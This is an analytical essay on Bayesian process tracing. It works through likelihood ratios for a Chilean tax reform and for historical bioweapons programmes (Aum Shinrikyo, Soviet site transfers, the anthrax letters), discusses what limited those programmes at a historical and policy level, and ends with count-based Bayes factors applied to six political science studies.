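A finance ministry informant told Fairfield that the government had tried several times to agree with business on ending the subsidy, without success. These talks took place after 2001. Fairfield and Charman gave this report a likelihood of 40% under the equity appeal hypothesis, since something new was evidently needed in 2005. They gave it 0.04% under the shrinking assets hypothesis, because business owners who no longer cared about the subsidy should have been willing to give it up. Unlike the evidence of the earlier failed reforms, this report distinguishes between the two hypotheses.

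A technical adviser told right-wing legislators that abolishing the subsidy was a mistake, and they answered that they would lose votes if they didn't approve the abolition. The likelihood of this evidence is 50% under the equity-appeal explanation and 0.05% under either the party-system or the shrinking-assets explanation. It is also 50% under the median-voter explanation, in which legislators act to win votes, so the adviser's report doesn't help distinguish that explanation from the equity appeal.

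The deputy, an experienced member of the right, told Fairfield that, to protect its presidential candidate, the party had accepted something it would normally have opposed. Politicians rarely admit this, so the likelihood of the statement is only 5% under the equity appeal hypothesis. It is 0.005% or 0.006% under the rival hypotheses, because the deputy would have had to tell an embarrassing story that was also false. The statement is therefore excellent evidence for the equity appeal, even though it is improbable under that hypothesis, because it is far less probable under the rivals.

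With equal priors, the totals in the table are also the posterior odds. Fairfield and Charman tried two unequal priors as well. The first put the median-voter explanation 45 dB below the others, because of a large literature against it, and raised the final odds against it to 160 dB. The second represented a sceptic who puts the equity appeal 50 dB below every rival, a prior probability of about 0.0003%. After the evidence, the sceptic's odds in favour of the equity appeal are 106, 83 and 65 dB against its three rivals, a probability above 99.9999%.

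These totals are too large to believe. Even the smallest, 115 dB, corresponds to odds of about 300 billion to 1, and nobody can be that sure why a parliament passed a bill. The true explanation may not be among the four hypotheses. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that the equity appeal and the shrinking assets might have worked together, a possibility their hypotheses exclude by assumption.

They also tested how much the result depends on their likelihoods. When they divided the strong ratios by ten and cut the ratio for the government interviews from 10 to 2, the total against the median voter fell from 115 dB to 68 dB. Dividing the strong ratios by fifty lowered it to about 40 dB. At that level, a reader who starts from even odds would still be convinced, but a sceptic who starts at −50 dB would favour the median-voter explanation by about 10 dB. The conclusion therefore holds with either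 a very sceptical prior or much weaker evidence, but not with both.

They admit that they chose the 20% likelihood for the failed reforms "somewhat arbitrarily", and they say it is extremely hard to judge how one observation changes the probability of another. When an observation is nearly impossible under a hypothesis, the analyst has to imagine a world where the hypothesis is true and the observation occurred anyway, then decide what else would be likely there.

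They also repeated the exercise with the observations in a different order, which by the product rule cannot change the total. They would have accepted a discrepancy of about 3 dB, but on the first attempt the likelihood of the whole body of evidence differed by several orders of magnitude for some hypotheses. They then went back and forth between the two versions, adjusting the numbers until the totals agreed. This removed real inconsistencies, but the final agreement is not independent confirmation.

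Part of that agreement comes from a simplification. The deputy's admission is less surprising after the newspaper report, so they made it five times more probable there than when it comes first. They used the same factor under all four hypotheses because they saw no reliable way to set different ones. A common factor cancels out of every likelihood ratio, so each right-wing source after the first kept its full weight. But if the party-system explanation were true and a false story about lost votes had already spread through the right, the deputy might repeat that story with a probability of, say, 1%. The probability under the equity appeal is 5%, so the admission would then be worth 7 dB instead of 30.

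### Van Evera's tests as pairs of ratios

Van Evera's four tests differ in what the analyst learns from finding a piece of evidence and from looking for it without success. Each outcome has its own likelihood ratio. If the evidence has probability *p* under one hypothesis and *q* under a rival, finding it gives a ratio of *p*/*q*, and not finding it gives (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The table compares two explanations of why the fictional group failed, lack of skill and lack of knowledge. All the probabilities are illustrative, and positive decibels favour skill:

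| Test | Evidence | *p* (skill) | *q* (knowledge) | If found | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The group tried to recruit an experienced technician | 0.6 | 0.4 | +1.8 dB | −1.8 dB |
| Hoop | Members attempted practical work | 0.99 | 0.6 | +2.2 dB | −16 dB |
| Smoking gun | A private diary from the time describes understanding the method but failing in practice | 0.2 | 0.002 | +20 dB | −1 dB |
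| Doubly decisive | Experts with the group's full records find its written plan sound | 0.99 | 0.01 | +20 dB | −20 dB |

A group that never attempted any practical work is very unlikely to have failed for lack of practical skill, so failing the hoop test counts 16 dB against the skill explanation. Passing it adds almost no support, because many groups without the right knowledge would also have tried. Finding the diary would strongly support the skill explanation, but its absence means little because most people don't keep one. These values for absence apply only if somebody has searched properly.

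The name of a test also depends on the rival hypothesis. The experts' verdict that the plan was sound is doubly decisive between the skill and knowledge hypotheses. It is worth about 0 dB between skill and organisation, because a group that fell apart could just as easily have had a sound plan.

Fairfield's own work shows how Van Evera's test categories can mislead. In an appendix to her 2013 article, she applied the tests to the Chilean reform. She treated the government interviews as strong support for the equity appeal, and the failed reforms and failed talks with business as weak support. In the Bayesian version, the interviews were the least informative item overall, while the other two mostly scored between 26 and 30 dB. Fairfield and Charman attribute the difference to comparing the equity appeal with specific rival hypotheses. The original appendix had asked only whether the appeal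 had an effect.

The tests are still useful for planning research. A hoop test is worth doing early, because failing it may save a lot of work. A researcher looking for a smoking gun shouldn't be discouraged by not finding one.

### Ranges, detail and the number of analysts

Humphreys and Jacobs allow a range of probabilities where a single value would be too precise. Fairfield and Charman reply that this only moves the arbitrariness to the ends of the range, and that ranges are awkward to use in Bayes' rule when there are several hypotheses. A range also adds little when interpreting a single observation, because an analyst who thinks a likelihood is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 should use the average, 0.4.

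Ranges are more useful for seeing how errors build up. With six observations, an analyst who overstates each one by 3 dB overstates the total by 18 dB. If the errors are about that size but fall randomly in both directions, the total is typically wrong by only about 7 dB. Consistent overstatement seems more likely when one person with a favourite explanation supplies all the numbers. A sensible approach is to enter a single value for each observation, write down the lowest value one could defend for each, and recalculate the total with all the low values.

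The analyst must also decide how finely to divide the evidence. Fairfield and Charman recommend combining similar information from similar sources, and separating observations that favour different hypotheses or come from different kinds of people. They treated the official and the former president as one observation because the two had surely discussed the reform with each other. A presidential adviser gave Fairfield a similar account, which they judged added very little. Every new piece needs its own likelihoods and a judgement about its links to all the others, so finer division adds work even though it looks more rigorous. Very coarse pieces are hard to assess too, because nobody can easily say how probable a whole archive is.

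Fairfield and Charman worked out their numbers together. On a contested subject, it is better for several analysts to assign weights separately before they talk, because afterwards nobody can tell whether they agree or are deferring to each other. If the group wants a single figure, it should average the decibels, not the ratios. Suppose three analysts judge that an observation favours skill over knowledge by 2, 4 and 50 to 1. The average ratio is about 19 to 1 for skill. If they had expressed the same judgements as ratios of knowledge to skill, the average would correspond to only about 4 to 1 for skill. Averaging the decibels gives 8.7 dB, or about 7 to 1 for skill, whichever way the ratios are expressed.

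The reason one analyst gave a ratio of 50 matters more than the average. That analyst may trust the source more, or know something about the group that the others don't.

### Errors and how to spot them

The most basic error is to confuse the likelihood, P(E | H), with the posterior, P(H | E). *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* (Pandya, 2025) begins with the same distinction in law, separating the probability that an item of evidence exists if a fact is true from the probability that the fact is true given the item. Suppose 90% of groups that fail for lack of skill complain about the practical work, and 60% of groups do under each of the other two explanations. If the three explanations start out equally probable, the probability that a group with this complaint failed for lack of skill is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 43%, rather than 90%. A telltale sign of the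 error is a row of likelihoods that adds up to exactly 1 across the hypotheses, since only posteriors have to do that.

An analyst may also count only the evidence that supports a favoured explanation. Five observations worth 3 dB each total 15 dB, but three omitted ones at −4 dB each would reduce that to 3 dB. This mistake usually produces a table in which every entry has the same sign. The Chilean table has no negative entries, which may simply reflect that Fairfield and Charman chose the case because the evidence was so clear. But they analysed the observations on which Fairfield had based her argument, and a critic could reasonably ask what a supporter of the median-voter explanation would have added.

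Evidence can seem to support a hypothesis only because nobody has checked how well it fits the rival hypotheses. Fairfield and Charman's seventh observation is an example. Another right-wing deputy told Fairfield that the party's candidate had agreed with the president's proposal and that the party had therefore supported it. This fits the equity appeal hypothesis, but a loyal deputy would also say it under any of the other three. Fairfield and Charman put its likelihood at around 50% under all four hypotheses, so its weight of evidence is 0 dB. In a bioweapons case, "the project took longer than planned" is probably this kind of observation. If the written justification explains why an observation fits one hypothesis but doesn't mention the others, the analyst has not yet judged a likelihood ratio.

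A less obvious error is to compare a hypothesis with its bare negation. "The equity appeal did not cause the reform" covers three very different explanations, so the likelihood of the evidence under it depends on their prior probabilities. The failed earlier reforms have a likelihood of 0.02% under each of the party system and the median voter, and 10% under shrinking assets. With equal priors these average to 3.3%. If the median voter is almost ruled out beforehand, the average is 5%. (The appendix gives 4.7% and 6%, which don't follow from its own likelihoods.) The likelihood under the equity appeal is 20%, so the same observation favours it by 7.8 dB in the first case and 6 dB in the second. If the weight of evidence changes when only the priors have changed, one of the hypotheses usually combines several rivals.

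### How programme evaluators use the method

Evaluators of development programmes use process tracing to judge whether a programme caused a change by the means its designers intended. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, part of a toolkit from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), describes the method as a way to assess how strongly the evidence supports a specified account of how a change happened when the outcome is already known.

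Before a programme starts, evaluators can decide which records would separate their explanation from its rivals, and require staff to keep them. Staff may then produce the records that evaluators want to see, so the best indicators are ones that are hard to produce unless the programme works as intended. Historians of weapons programmes cannot choose which documents survive, but they can write down the likelihoods of what an archive might contain before opening it. That makes it harder to decide afterwards that the favoured hypothesis predicted whatever turned up.

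IIED also states that evaluators can use process tracing to learn how and why a cause produced an effect, but not to estimate the net effect of an intervention. The worked example therefore has to rely on the trials for the effect of AI help.

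## Weighing the historical bioweapons cases

The worked example uses three observations from historical cases. A wealthy sect with trained scientists failed to make a working biological weapon. State programmes struggled to repeat at one site what they had achieved at another, even with written instructions. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to one skilled insider. Each observation is given an illustrative likelihood under each of the knowledge, skill and organisation hypotheses, conditional on the earlier observations.

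None of these cases is an ideal test. The sect, Aum Shinrikyo, was far richer than most small groups, a state laboratory is not a small group, and the letters killed five people, below the worked example's threshold of ten. But there are few alternatives. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts Aum's programme and the letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind.

### Aum Shinrikyo

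Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled some two dozen properties. It spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections, won almost no votes, and changed its aim from surviving the apocalypse to causing it. It tried to make and use biological weapons in 1990 and again from 1992 to 1993, but as far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody.

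Most of the detail comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Some of the interviewees were on death row. Japanese investigators had shown more interest in the chemical weapons programme than in the biological one, because the chemical programme had killed people. A second edition in 2012 added more insider testimony. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarised its findings and gave his own assessment.

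Aum had money and some relevant expertise. The head of its biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But according to Bleek, the programme head lacked hands-on skill with the kind of organism the sect was trying to use. Danzig made the same point when he presented the report, saying that such work requires "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

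This is roughly what one would expect if hands-on skill is the main obstacle for small groups, so the likelihood under the skill hypothesis is 0.6. The likelihood under the organisation hypothesis is also 0.6, because the sect managed the work badly. In late 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took this to mean a raid was imminent and dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed biological work in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim. Bleek thinks bungling contributed as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty of the task did.

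The likelihood of the observation is 0.3 under the knowledge hypothesis and 0.6 under each of the skill and organisation hypotheses. Failure alone is almost no evidence, so this difference comes from the details of the case. A group with scientific training, plenty of money and several years to work should have been able to fill many of the gaps that a teacher could explain. The observation therefore favours skill over knowledge by 2 to 1 (3 dB) but does not distinguish skill from organisation (0 dB).

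A defender of the knowledge hypothesis would object that people trained in a neighbouring field can still not know what to do. Aum kept failing without finding out why, and an experienced teacher might have told it. If this objection raises the likelihood of the observation under the knowledge hypothesis to 0.5, the observation favours the skill hypothesis by only 0.8 dB.

Aum's chemical weapons are an argument for skill over organisation. The sect had the same leader, money and secrecy when it made a chemical weapon that killed people, so bad organisation alone cannot explain why its biological work failed. Lowering the likelihood under organisation to 0.4 would give skill a further 1.8 dB. The comparison is imperfect, though, because several of the sect's chemical products also failed when it tried to assassinate individuals with them.

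Bleek calls Aum's biological failure "over determined", meaning that if the group had overcome one obstacle, another would probably have stopped it. This limits how much anyone can learn from the case, because when several obstacles are each enough to stop a group, we can't tell from its failure which was largest.

### Moving a weapon from one site to another

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes the clearest state example, a Soviet weapon designed at a Russian institute and produced at a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The institute sent the plant the starting material and extensive written protocols, but production still took five years to achieve. The plant's staff closed the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took a further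 three years of testing. The site that received a second Soviet weapon also could not produce it until the designers came to help.

Her explanation is that a protocol records only what its writers can put into words. Some of the rest is held by individuals, who may not be aware of it, and some by teams, which tend to lose it when they split up. In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argued that organisation and management limit success in small programmes, such as South Africa's and Aum's, as much as in large ones, and that secrecy makes matters worse by restricting the spread of knowledge.

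She published a book under the same title in 2014. Four scholars reviewed it, and she replied, in a 2016 roundtable (Eden, Egert and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). One reviewer, Philip Egert, noted that the United States also had delays and repeated failures when it moved weapons work between sites and teams, and that Aum lost hands-on skill when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

The likelihood of this observation is 0.6 under the skill hypothesis, 0.2 under the knowledge hypothesis and 0.4 under the organisation hypothesis. The knowledge figure is low because the receiving sites had professional staff, a state budget and the designers' own instructions. If small groups chiefly lack knowledge that can be explained, instructions that good should have supplied most of what the sites needed. The organisation figure is higher because a state plant does not have to recruit in secret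 or worry that its members will lose interest. The obstacle named in that hypothesis was therefore mostly absent, and the transfer could have gone well or badly. The observation favours skill over knowledge by 4.8 dB and over organisation by 1.8 dB.

The most important objection is that the visiting team may have contributed knowledge as well as skill, since a good teacher can explain more than a protocol contains, and anything explained counts as knowledge here. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, Ouagrham-Gormley's book distinguishes between hands-on skill that people could put into words but discover only by working together, and skill that can't be put into words at all. The five years at Stepnogorsk show that documents were not enough, but not how much of the missing knowledge the visitors could have explained in conversation. If they could have explained most of it, the likelihood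 under the knowledge hypothesis might be 0.4, and the observation would favour skill over knowledge by only 1.8 dB.

This objection matters for AI because a system that answers questions resembles a teacher more than a protocol. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that novices cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even correct advice does not give them laboratory skills or the experience to adapt that advice to local conditions. Both claims are plausible, but the Soviet case cannot settle them because nobody at Stepnogorsk had an AI system to consult.

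Supporters of the organisation hypothesis can cite her work, since she attributes the results of these programmes to management and structure as well as to skill. The Soviet programme suffered from rivalry, political interference and falsified results. Raising the likelihood under organisation to 0.6 would make organisation and skill equally well supported. Two of the reviewers, Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was so badly organised. She replied that some directors and politicians had managed to overcome the system's defects. She also blamed political interference, among other things, for Iraq's failure, while in South Africa the programme's director had complete freedom and used it for personal gain. These explanations may all be correct, but an account of organisation that can explain success and failure, interference and freedom,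 does not make any particular outcome very probable. This is a reason to keep the likelihood under organisation in the middle of the range.

Hymans also complained that the book never clearly defined success. A programme can fall short of what an army wants and still be very dangerous. He cited an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the accident involved an unfinished product, and that by an "effective working weapon" she meant one that can cause mass casualties. Hymans's argument is stronger for the worked example, where ten deaths count as an attack. Years of trouble in meeting a demanding military standard are weaker evidence about what stops people from meeting a much lower one, which is a reason to move all three likelihoods closer together.

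### The anthrax letters

In October 2001 somebody sent letters containing anthrax through the US mail. Twenty-two people developed the disease and five died, according to the National Academies' *Review of the Scientific Approaches used During the FBI's Investigation*. When the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, it announced that Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher, had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

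No court tested this conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 as investigators began to focus on him. Government Technology reported that the federal prosecutor, Jeffrey Taylor, was confident he could prove Ivins's guilt to a jury, but also said Ivins would have been presumed innocent at trial. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) records that investigators had already eliminated another scientist as a suspect.

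The scientific evidence was supposed to link the letters to material in Ivins's keeping. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the official claim that investigators had "conclusively determined" which batch was the source. The National Research Council's independent *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, did not support that degree of certainty. According to The Washington Times (2011), the review committee found that the data had provided leads but could not rule out other sources. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The Associated Press (2011) added that the panel had not contradicted the FBI's conclusion about Ivins, and that the FBI said it had also relied on traditional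 detective work.

The observation is therefore that the FBI attributed the letters to one skilled insider, and that independent scientists found the laboratory evidence consistent with this but inconclusive. Its likelihood is 0.4 under the knowledge hypothesis and 0.5 under the skill hypothesis. These values are close because a professional researcher has both knowledge and skill. The likelihood is only 0.2 under the organisation hypothesis, because if the hardest part were assembling a team and holding it together, we would expect a deadly attack to come from a group that had done so, rather than from a man acting alone, as the FBI concluded.

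A critic could reply that someone who works alone has no colleagues to recruit, no quarrels to settle and nobody who might inform on him. Ivins would then show what can happen when the organisational obstacle is missing, just as he shows what can happen when the skill obstacle is missing. Many other scientists presumably had the training to do something similar, yet the record contains no second attack like this one. They may have lacked a sustained intention to kill, which the organisation hypothesis includes. Raising the likelihood under organisation from 0.2 to 0.5 for these reasons would remove the whole 4 dB by which the letters favour skill over organisation. This objection is strong, and the 0.2 is the hardest of the nine likelihoods to defend.

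The doubts about the laboratory evidence matter much less. If the culprit was a different insider with similar training, the FBI named the wrong person but was right about the kind of person, and the likelihoods stay the same. The attribution is misleading only if it is wrong about the attacker's skill or about his having worked alone. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of this, and that the FBI would then have reached the same conclusion with a probability of 0.3 whichever hypothesis is true. The likelihood under skill becomes

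0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46,

and the same calculation gives 0.38 under knowledge and 0.22 under organisation. The advantage of skill over organisation falls from 4 to 3.2 dB. A dispute that took up years of expert effort and matters greatly to the question of one man's guilt is worth less than 1 dB here.

### The combined result

Multiplying the illustrative likelihoods down each column gives the likelihood of the whole case record. With a prior of one third for each hypothesis, dividing each product by their sum, 0.252, gives the posterior:

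| | Knowledge | Skill | Organisation | Skill against knowledge | Skill against organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological work failed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 dB | 0 dB |
| State programmes struggled to transfer weapons | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 dB | 1.8 dB |
| FBI attributed the letters to one insider | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 dB | 4.0 dB |
| Product | 0.024 | 0.18 | 0.048 | 8.8 dB | 5.7 dB |
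| Posterior | 9.5% | 71.4% | 19.0% | | |

(The last total is slightly below the sum of its column because of rounding.)

The evidence behind the 71.4% is weaker than the figure makes it look. Together, the three observations favour skill over knowledge by less than the 10 dB that Fairfield and Charman assigned to a single pair of interviews in Chile. Using the informed prior from the worked example, which already leaned towards skill, would raise the figure to 82%.

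The likelihoods also depend on how much groups resemble one another. If the main obstacle in general is also the main obstacle for 80% of individual groups, and each of the other two is the main obstacle for 10%, then Aum's likelihoods of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 follow from moderate judgements about Aum itself. The evidence would have a probability of about 0.21 if a lack of knowledge stopped Aum, and about 0.64 if a lack of skill or organisation did. If the shares are only 60%, 20% and 20%, the same likelihoods require the evidence to have zero probability if a lack of knowledge stopped Aum, and nobody should be that certain.

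An analyst who accepts the lower shares should keep the judgements about individual cases but accept weaker evidence for the general hypotheses. Treating each observation as though it came from a single group, and working back from the table in the same way, gives posteriors of about 18% for knowledge, 55% for skill and 26% for organisation. Skill still leads, but by a much smaller margin. The worked example uses the stronger values, so it assumes that groups are fairly alike.

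Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous organism to work with, which is a reason to bring back access to materials as a fourth hypothesis. Suppose, again for illustration, that its likelihoods are 0.7 for Aum, 0.2 for the state programmes and 0.6 for the letters. Aum fits this hypothesis well, and so do letters sent by someone who worked with the material professionally. The state programmes fit it badly, because the receiving sites had the material and still struggled. With priors of one quarter and the other likelihoods unchanged, the posteriors are 54% for skill, 25% for access, 14% for organisation and 7% for knowledge. The state programmes affect the result more here than in the original comparison, because without them access would be the leading explanation.

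### The record as a whole

Three observations cover only a small part of the history. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) counts only about two dozen countries that have organised a state biological weapons programme since the beginning of the 20th century. No more than ten programmes were active at once, with the peak in the late 1970s. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The Soviet programme was an anomaly, employing tens of thousands of people and lasting more than six decades.

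The strongest evidence for hands-on skill therefore comes from the least typical programme. Someone who favours the skill hypothesis will say that this makes the evidence more convincing, because if an organisation with those resources needed the designers to come in person, a small group has little hope of managing with documents alone. A critic will say that a huge and secretive bureaucracy creates problems of its own, such as having to send a weapon to another republic. Both arguments are reasonable, because a small group in one building doesn't have to move its work between sites but does have to learn from people it has never met.

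Cross and Carus attribute the rarity of biological weapons mainly to their lack of military usefulness. They also take the absence of any known use since 2001 as a sign that states, and arguably non-state actors, have little interest in them. If they are right, there have been few attacks largely because there have been few attempts. Low interest lowers the expected number of attempts in 2027, but it does not explain what stops the attempts that do occur. It could also affect the case evidence. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, described the American programme as generally a low priority. A low-priority programme may do poor work for lack of attention, and an observer may then mistake neglect for technical difficulty.

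The choice of cases also matters. Ouagrham-Gormley left out a 1984 attack by a religious group in Oregon because the group had used a crude method with localised effects. The attack also wouldn't count as successful under the worked example's threshold of ten deaths, but a critic could fairly add it as evidence that a small group can hold together long enough to act. Secrecy and one-sided searching also distort the record, but how much they do so is a separate problem.

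### Whether newer tools have made skill less important

The most recent of these observations dates from 2001. Since then, biologists have gained tools that automate or standardise work that used to depend on hands-on skill, and training has spread. Hands-on skill may therefore have been the main obstacle in the 1990s but not now.

Specialists disagree about how far new technology has reduced the need for hands-on skill. According to Egert, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued in 2014 that people who overlook the practical and social difficulties of weapons work get a distorted picture of the threat from new biotechnology. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s people have repeatedly claimed that the latest innovation would remove the need for expertise. Eden admired her book but asked whether its argument would hold for newer tools, and exactly when hands-on skill would still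 be necessary. Cross and Carus regard the effect of AI on less skilled actors as unproven, but they cite Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey among those who argue that others have exaggerated the protection that hands-on skill provides. Past false alarms justify some scepticism about the next one, but they are weak evidence about a tool that differs from its predecessors in how much expertise it can replace.

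The hypotheses in the worked example describe a 2027 without AI help, so the only part of this dispute that bears on the case evidence is whether *other* changes since the 1990s have altered the ranking. Discounting the old cases because of AI as well would count its effect twice, since the uplift trials already account for it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the obstacle that was largest at the time of the cases is still the largest in a 2027 without AI. Otherwise, suppose the old ranking says nothing about the new one. In that event the case record is equally probable under all three hypotheses, with a likelihood of 0.084, the average of the three products in the earlier table. The likelihood under skill is then

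0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.084 = 0.132,

and the same calculation gives 0.054 under knowledge and 0.066 under organisation. The table shows the result for this and other illustrative chances:

| Chance that the old ranking still holds | Knowledge | Skill | Organisation | Skill against knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 71.4% | 19.0% | 8.8 dB |
| 80% | 14.3% | 63.8% | 21.9% | 6.5 dB |
| 50% | 21.4% | 52.4% | 26.2% | 3.9 dB |
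| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 dB |

The age of the cases thus weakens the likelihood ratio, and how much depends on how much the analyst thinks has changed. Only the bottom row justifies discarding the cases, and it requires certainty that the old ranking has no bearing on the new one. Few critics would claim that certainty, since living organisms are still difficult to work with and people still learn laboratory work partly by doing it. The worked example uses the top row, which most favours the skill hypothesis.

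Some critics claim that newer tools have reduced the need for skill in particular. The calculation above does not include this claim, because it treats every obstacle as equally likely to have become the largest, but the claim should be reflected in the prior. If the analyst lowers the prior for skill to one quarter, gives the other two hypotheses three eighths each, and keeps the 50% chance that the old ranking holds, the posteriors are 42% for skill, 32% for organisation and 26% for knowledge. Skill is still the most probable of the three, but its probability is now below 50%.

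## Correcting for shared sources, one-sided search and disputed weights

In the worked example, the historical cases favour skill over knowledge by 7.5 to 1, or 8.8 dB. That ratio is right only if the individual weights are right, each observation adds new information, and researchers were as likely to find evidence for knowledge as for skill. All three conditions are doubtful, and when one fails, the evidence usually looks stronger than it is.

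### How modest ratios become near certainty

López and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented study of a democratic breakdown. One hypothesis is that elites helped an authoritarian leader to power to keep the left out of government, and the rival is that weak institutions failed to stop him. The researcher has twelve observations. Nine favour the elite hypothesis, including a secret memo that sets out the plan, and three favour the rival. She gives each ordinary observation a ratio of 5 to 1 for the side it supports, and the memo 50 to 1. Three of the eight ordinary observations for the elite hypothesis cancel the three against it, which leaves a Bayes factor of

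5⁵ × 50 = 156,250.

Starting from even prior odds, the elite hypothesis now has a probability of 99.9994%. A colleague agrees on which hypothesis each observation supports, but thinks the likelihood ratios should be only 1.5 to 1 for each ordinary observation and 2 to 1 for the memo. His Bayes factor is 1.5⁵ × 2, or about 15, which gives a probability of 94%.

They differ by about 5 dB on an ordinary observation, which is hard to argue about for any single interview. But that difference is counted five times, and they differ by another 14 dB on the memo. The total gap is 40 dB, a factor of about 10,000, and neither hypothesis determines whose ratios are correct.

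### Counting observations instead of weighing them

López and colleagues start from what the two people agree on, which is the count of nine against three. They imagine a pool of every observation the researcher could have made, including interviews she never got and documents she never opened. Let θ be the share of that pool that favours the elite hypothesis. They take the elite hypothesis to imply that θ is above one half, and the rival to imply that it is one half or less. If each observation is an independent draw from the pool, the number *k* that favour the elite hypothesis, out of *N*, follows the binomial distribution:

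P(*k* | θ) = C(*N*, *k*) × θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^(*N* − *k*),

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*. Nine out of twelve has a probability of 0.24 if θ is 0.7, and about 0.0015 if θ is 0.3.

Neither hypothesis is limited to a single value of θ, so the researcher has to average over the possible values. To calculate the *uniform-weights Bayes factor*, she averages the probability of the count over all values of θ above one half, weighting them equally, and divides by the same kind of average over the values up to one half. To calculate the *worst-case Bayes factor*, she keeps the first average but divides it by the probability of the count when θ is exactly one half. When at least half the observations favour her hypothesis, the count is more probable at one half than at any other value the rival hypothesis allows, so no other weighting of the rival's values can produce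 a smaller Bayes factor.

Both can be worked out by hand. Let *S* be the sum of C(*N* + 1, *j*) for every *j* from 0 to *k*. Then

uniform-weights Bayes factor = *S* / (2^(*N* + 1) − *S*)

worst-case Bayes factor = *S* / ((*N* + 1) × C(*N*, *k*)).

For nine out of twelve, *S* is 7,814, 2¹³ is 8,192 and C(12, 9) is 220. The uniform-weights Bayes factor is 7,814/(8,192 − 7,814) = 20.67, and the worst-case one is 7,814/(13 × 220) = 2.73. In decibels these are 13.2 and 4.4, compared with 52 for the first researcher's weights and 12 for her colleague's.

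López and colleagues propose setting the rival aside if the first number is at least 20 and the second is above 1. Starting from even odds, a first number of at least 20 leaves the rival with a probability below 5%. Nine out of twelve just passes. It would fail for a researcher who expected plenty of evidence on both sides whichever hypothesis was true, because weights that express this view give a first number of 7.35. A researcher who expected almost no evidence for the false hypothesis would get 28.08. The answer therefore still depends on judgement, but through one stated assumption instead of twelve separate ratios.

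### How much bias and dependence the verdict can bear

The model assumes that favourable and unfavourable observations are equally easy to find. López and Bowers (2025), in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing*, an earlier method based on p-values, had already described why they might not be: interviewees may play down the rival explanation, and people may destroy documents before they reach an archive. They introduced a *bias factor*, ω, which is how many times as likely the search is to find any one favourable observation as any one unfavourable one. In the Bayesian version, the chance that a given finding is favourable changes from θ to

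ωθ / (ωθ + 1 − θ).

If ω is 2 and the pool is evenly divided, eight of the twelve findings will be favourable on average. Nine favourable findings are then unsurprising, and the two Bayes factors fall to 2.85 and 0.67.

The uniform-weights figure falls to 20 when ω is 1.01, so a search just 1% more likely to find favourable evidence would reverse the verdict. But the figure was barely above 20 to begin with, and a Bayes factor of 19.9 represents almost the same evidence as one of 20.67. The worst-case figure does not fall to 1 until ω reaches 1.56. The collapse at ω = 2 is more worrying, because a researcher could easily search that unevenly without noticing.

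Observations may also be correlated, for example because several come from one interview or because documents quote one another. López and colleagues recalculated the uniform-weights Bayes factor with the same correlation between every pair of observations. A correlation of 0.02, which nobody could detect by reading twelve documents, lowers the factor from 20.67 to 13.78 and changes the verdict. The factor falls to 5.51 at a correlation of 0.10 and to 2.21 at 0.30.

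Correlation also makes lopsided counts more common. If the pool is evenly divided, twelve independent observations will include nine or more that favor the elite hypothesis 7.3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.30, this happens 29.3% of the time, so a researcher who ignored the correlation would dismiss an equally well-supported rival in nearly three studies out of ten.

### Six published studies

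López and colleagues applied the method to six political science articles. Two AI agents coded the observations in each, one reading the article charitably and the other sceptically. An observation counted only if both put it on the same side, and the researchers then checked the coding by hand. The last two columns show the bias factor, and the number of favourable observations moved to the other side, that would overturn each verdict:

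| Subject | For and against | Uniform-weights | Worst-case | Bias factor | Observations moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's turn against fringe claims | 12, 0 | 8,191 | 630 | 5.49 | 4 |
| Mass killings in Indonesia, 1965–66 | 14, 3 | 264 | 21.34 | 1.74 | 2 |
| Refugee laws in Latin America | 11, 2 | 154 | 14.91 | 1.70 | 2 |
| A Catholic party in 19th-century Prussia | 8, 2 | 29.57 | 4.00 | 1.14 | 1 |
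| Land reform in Scandinavia | 9, 3 | 20.67 | 2.73 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Norway's 2019 benefits reform | 7, 4 | 4.16 | 0.83 | fails already | fails already |

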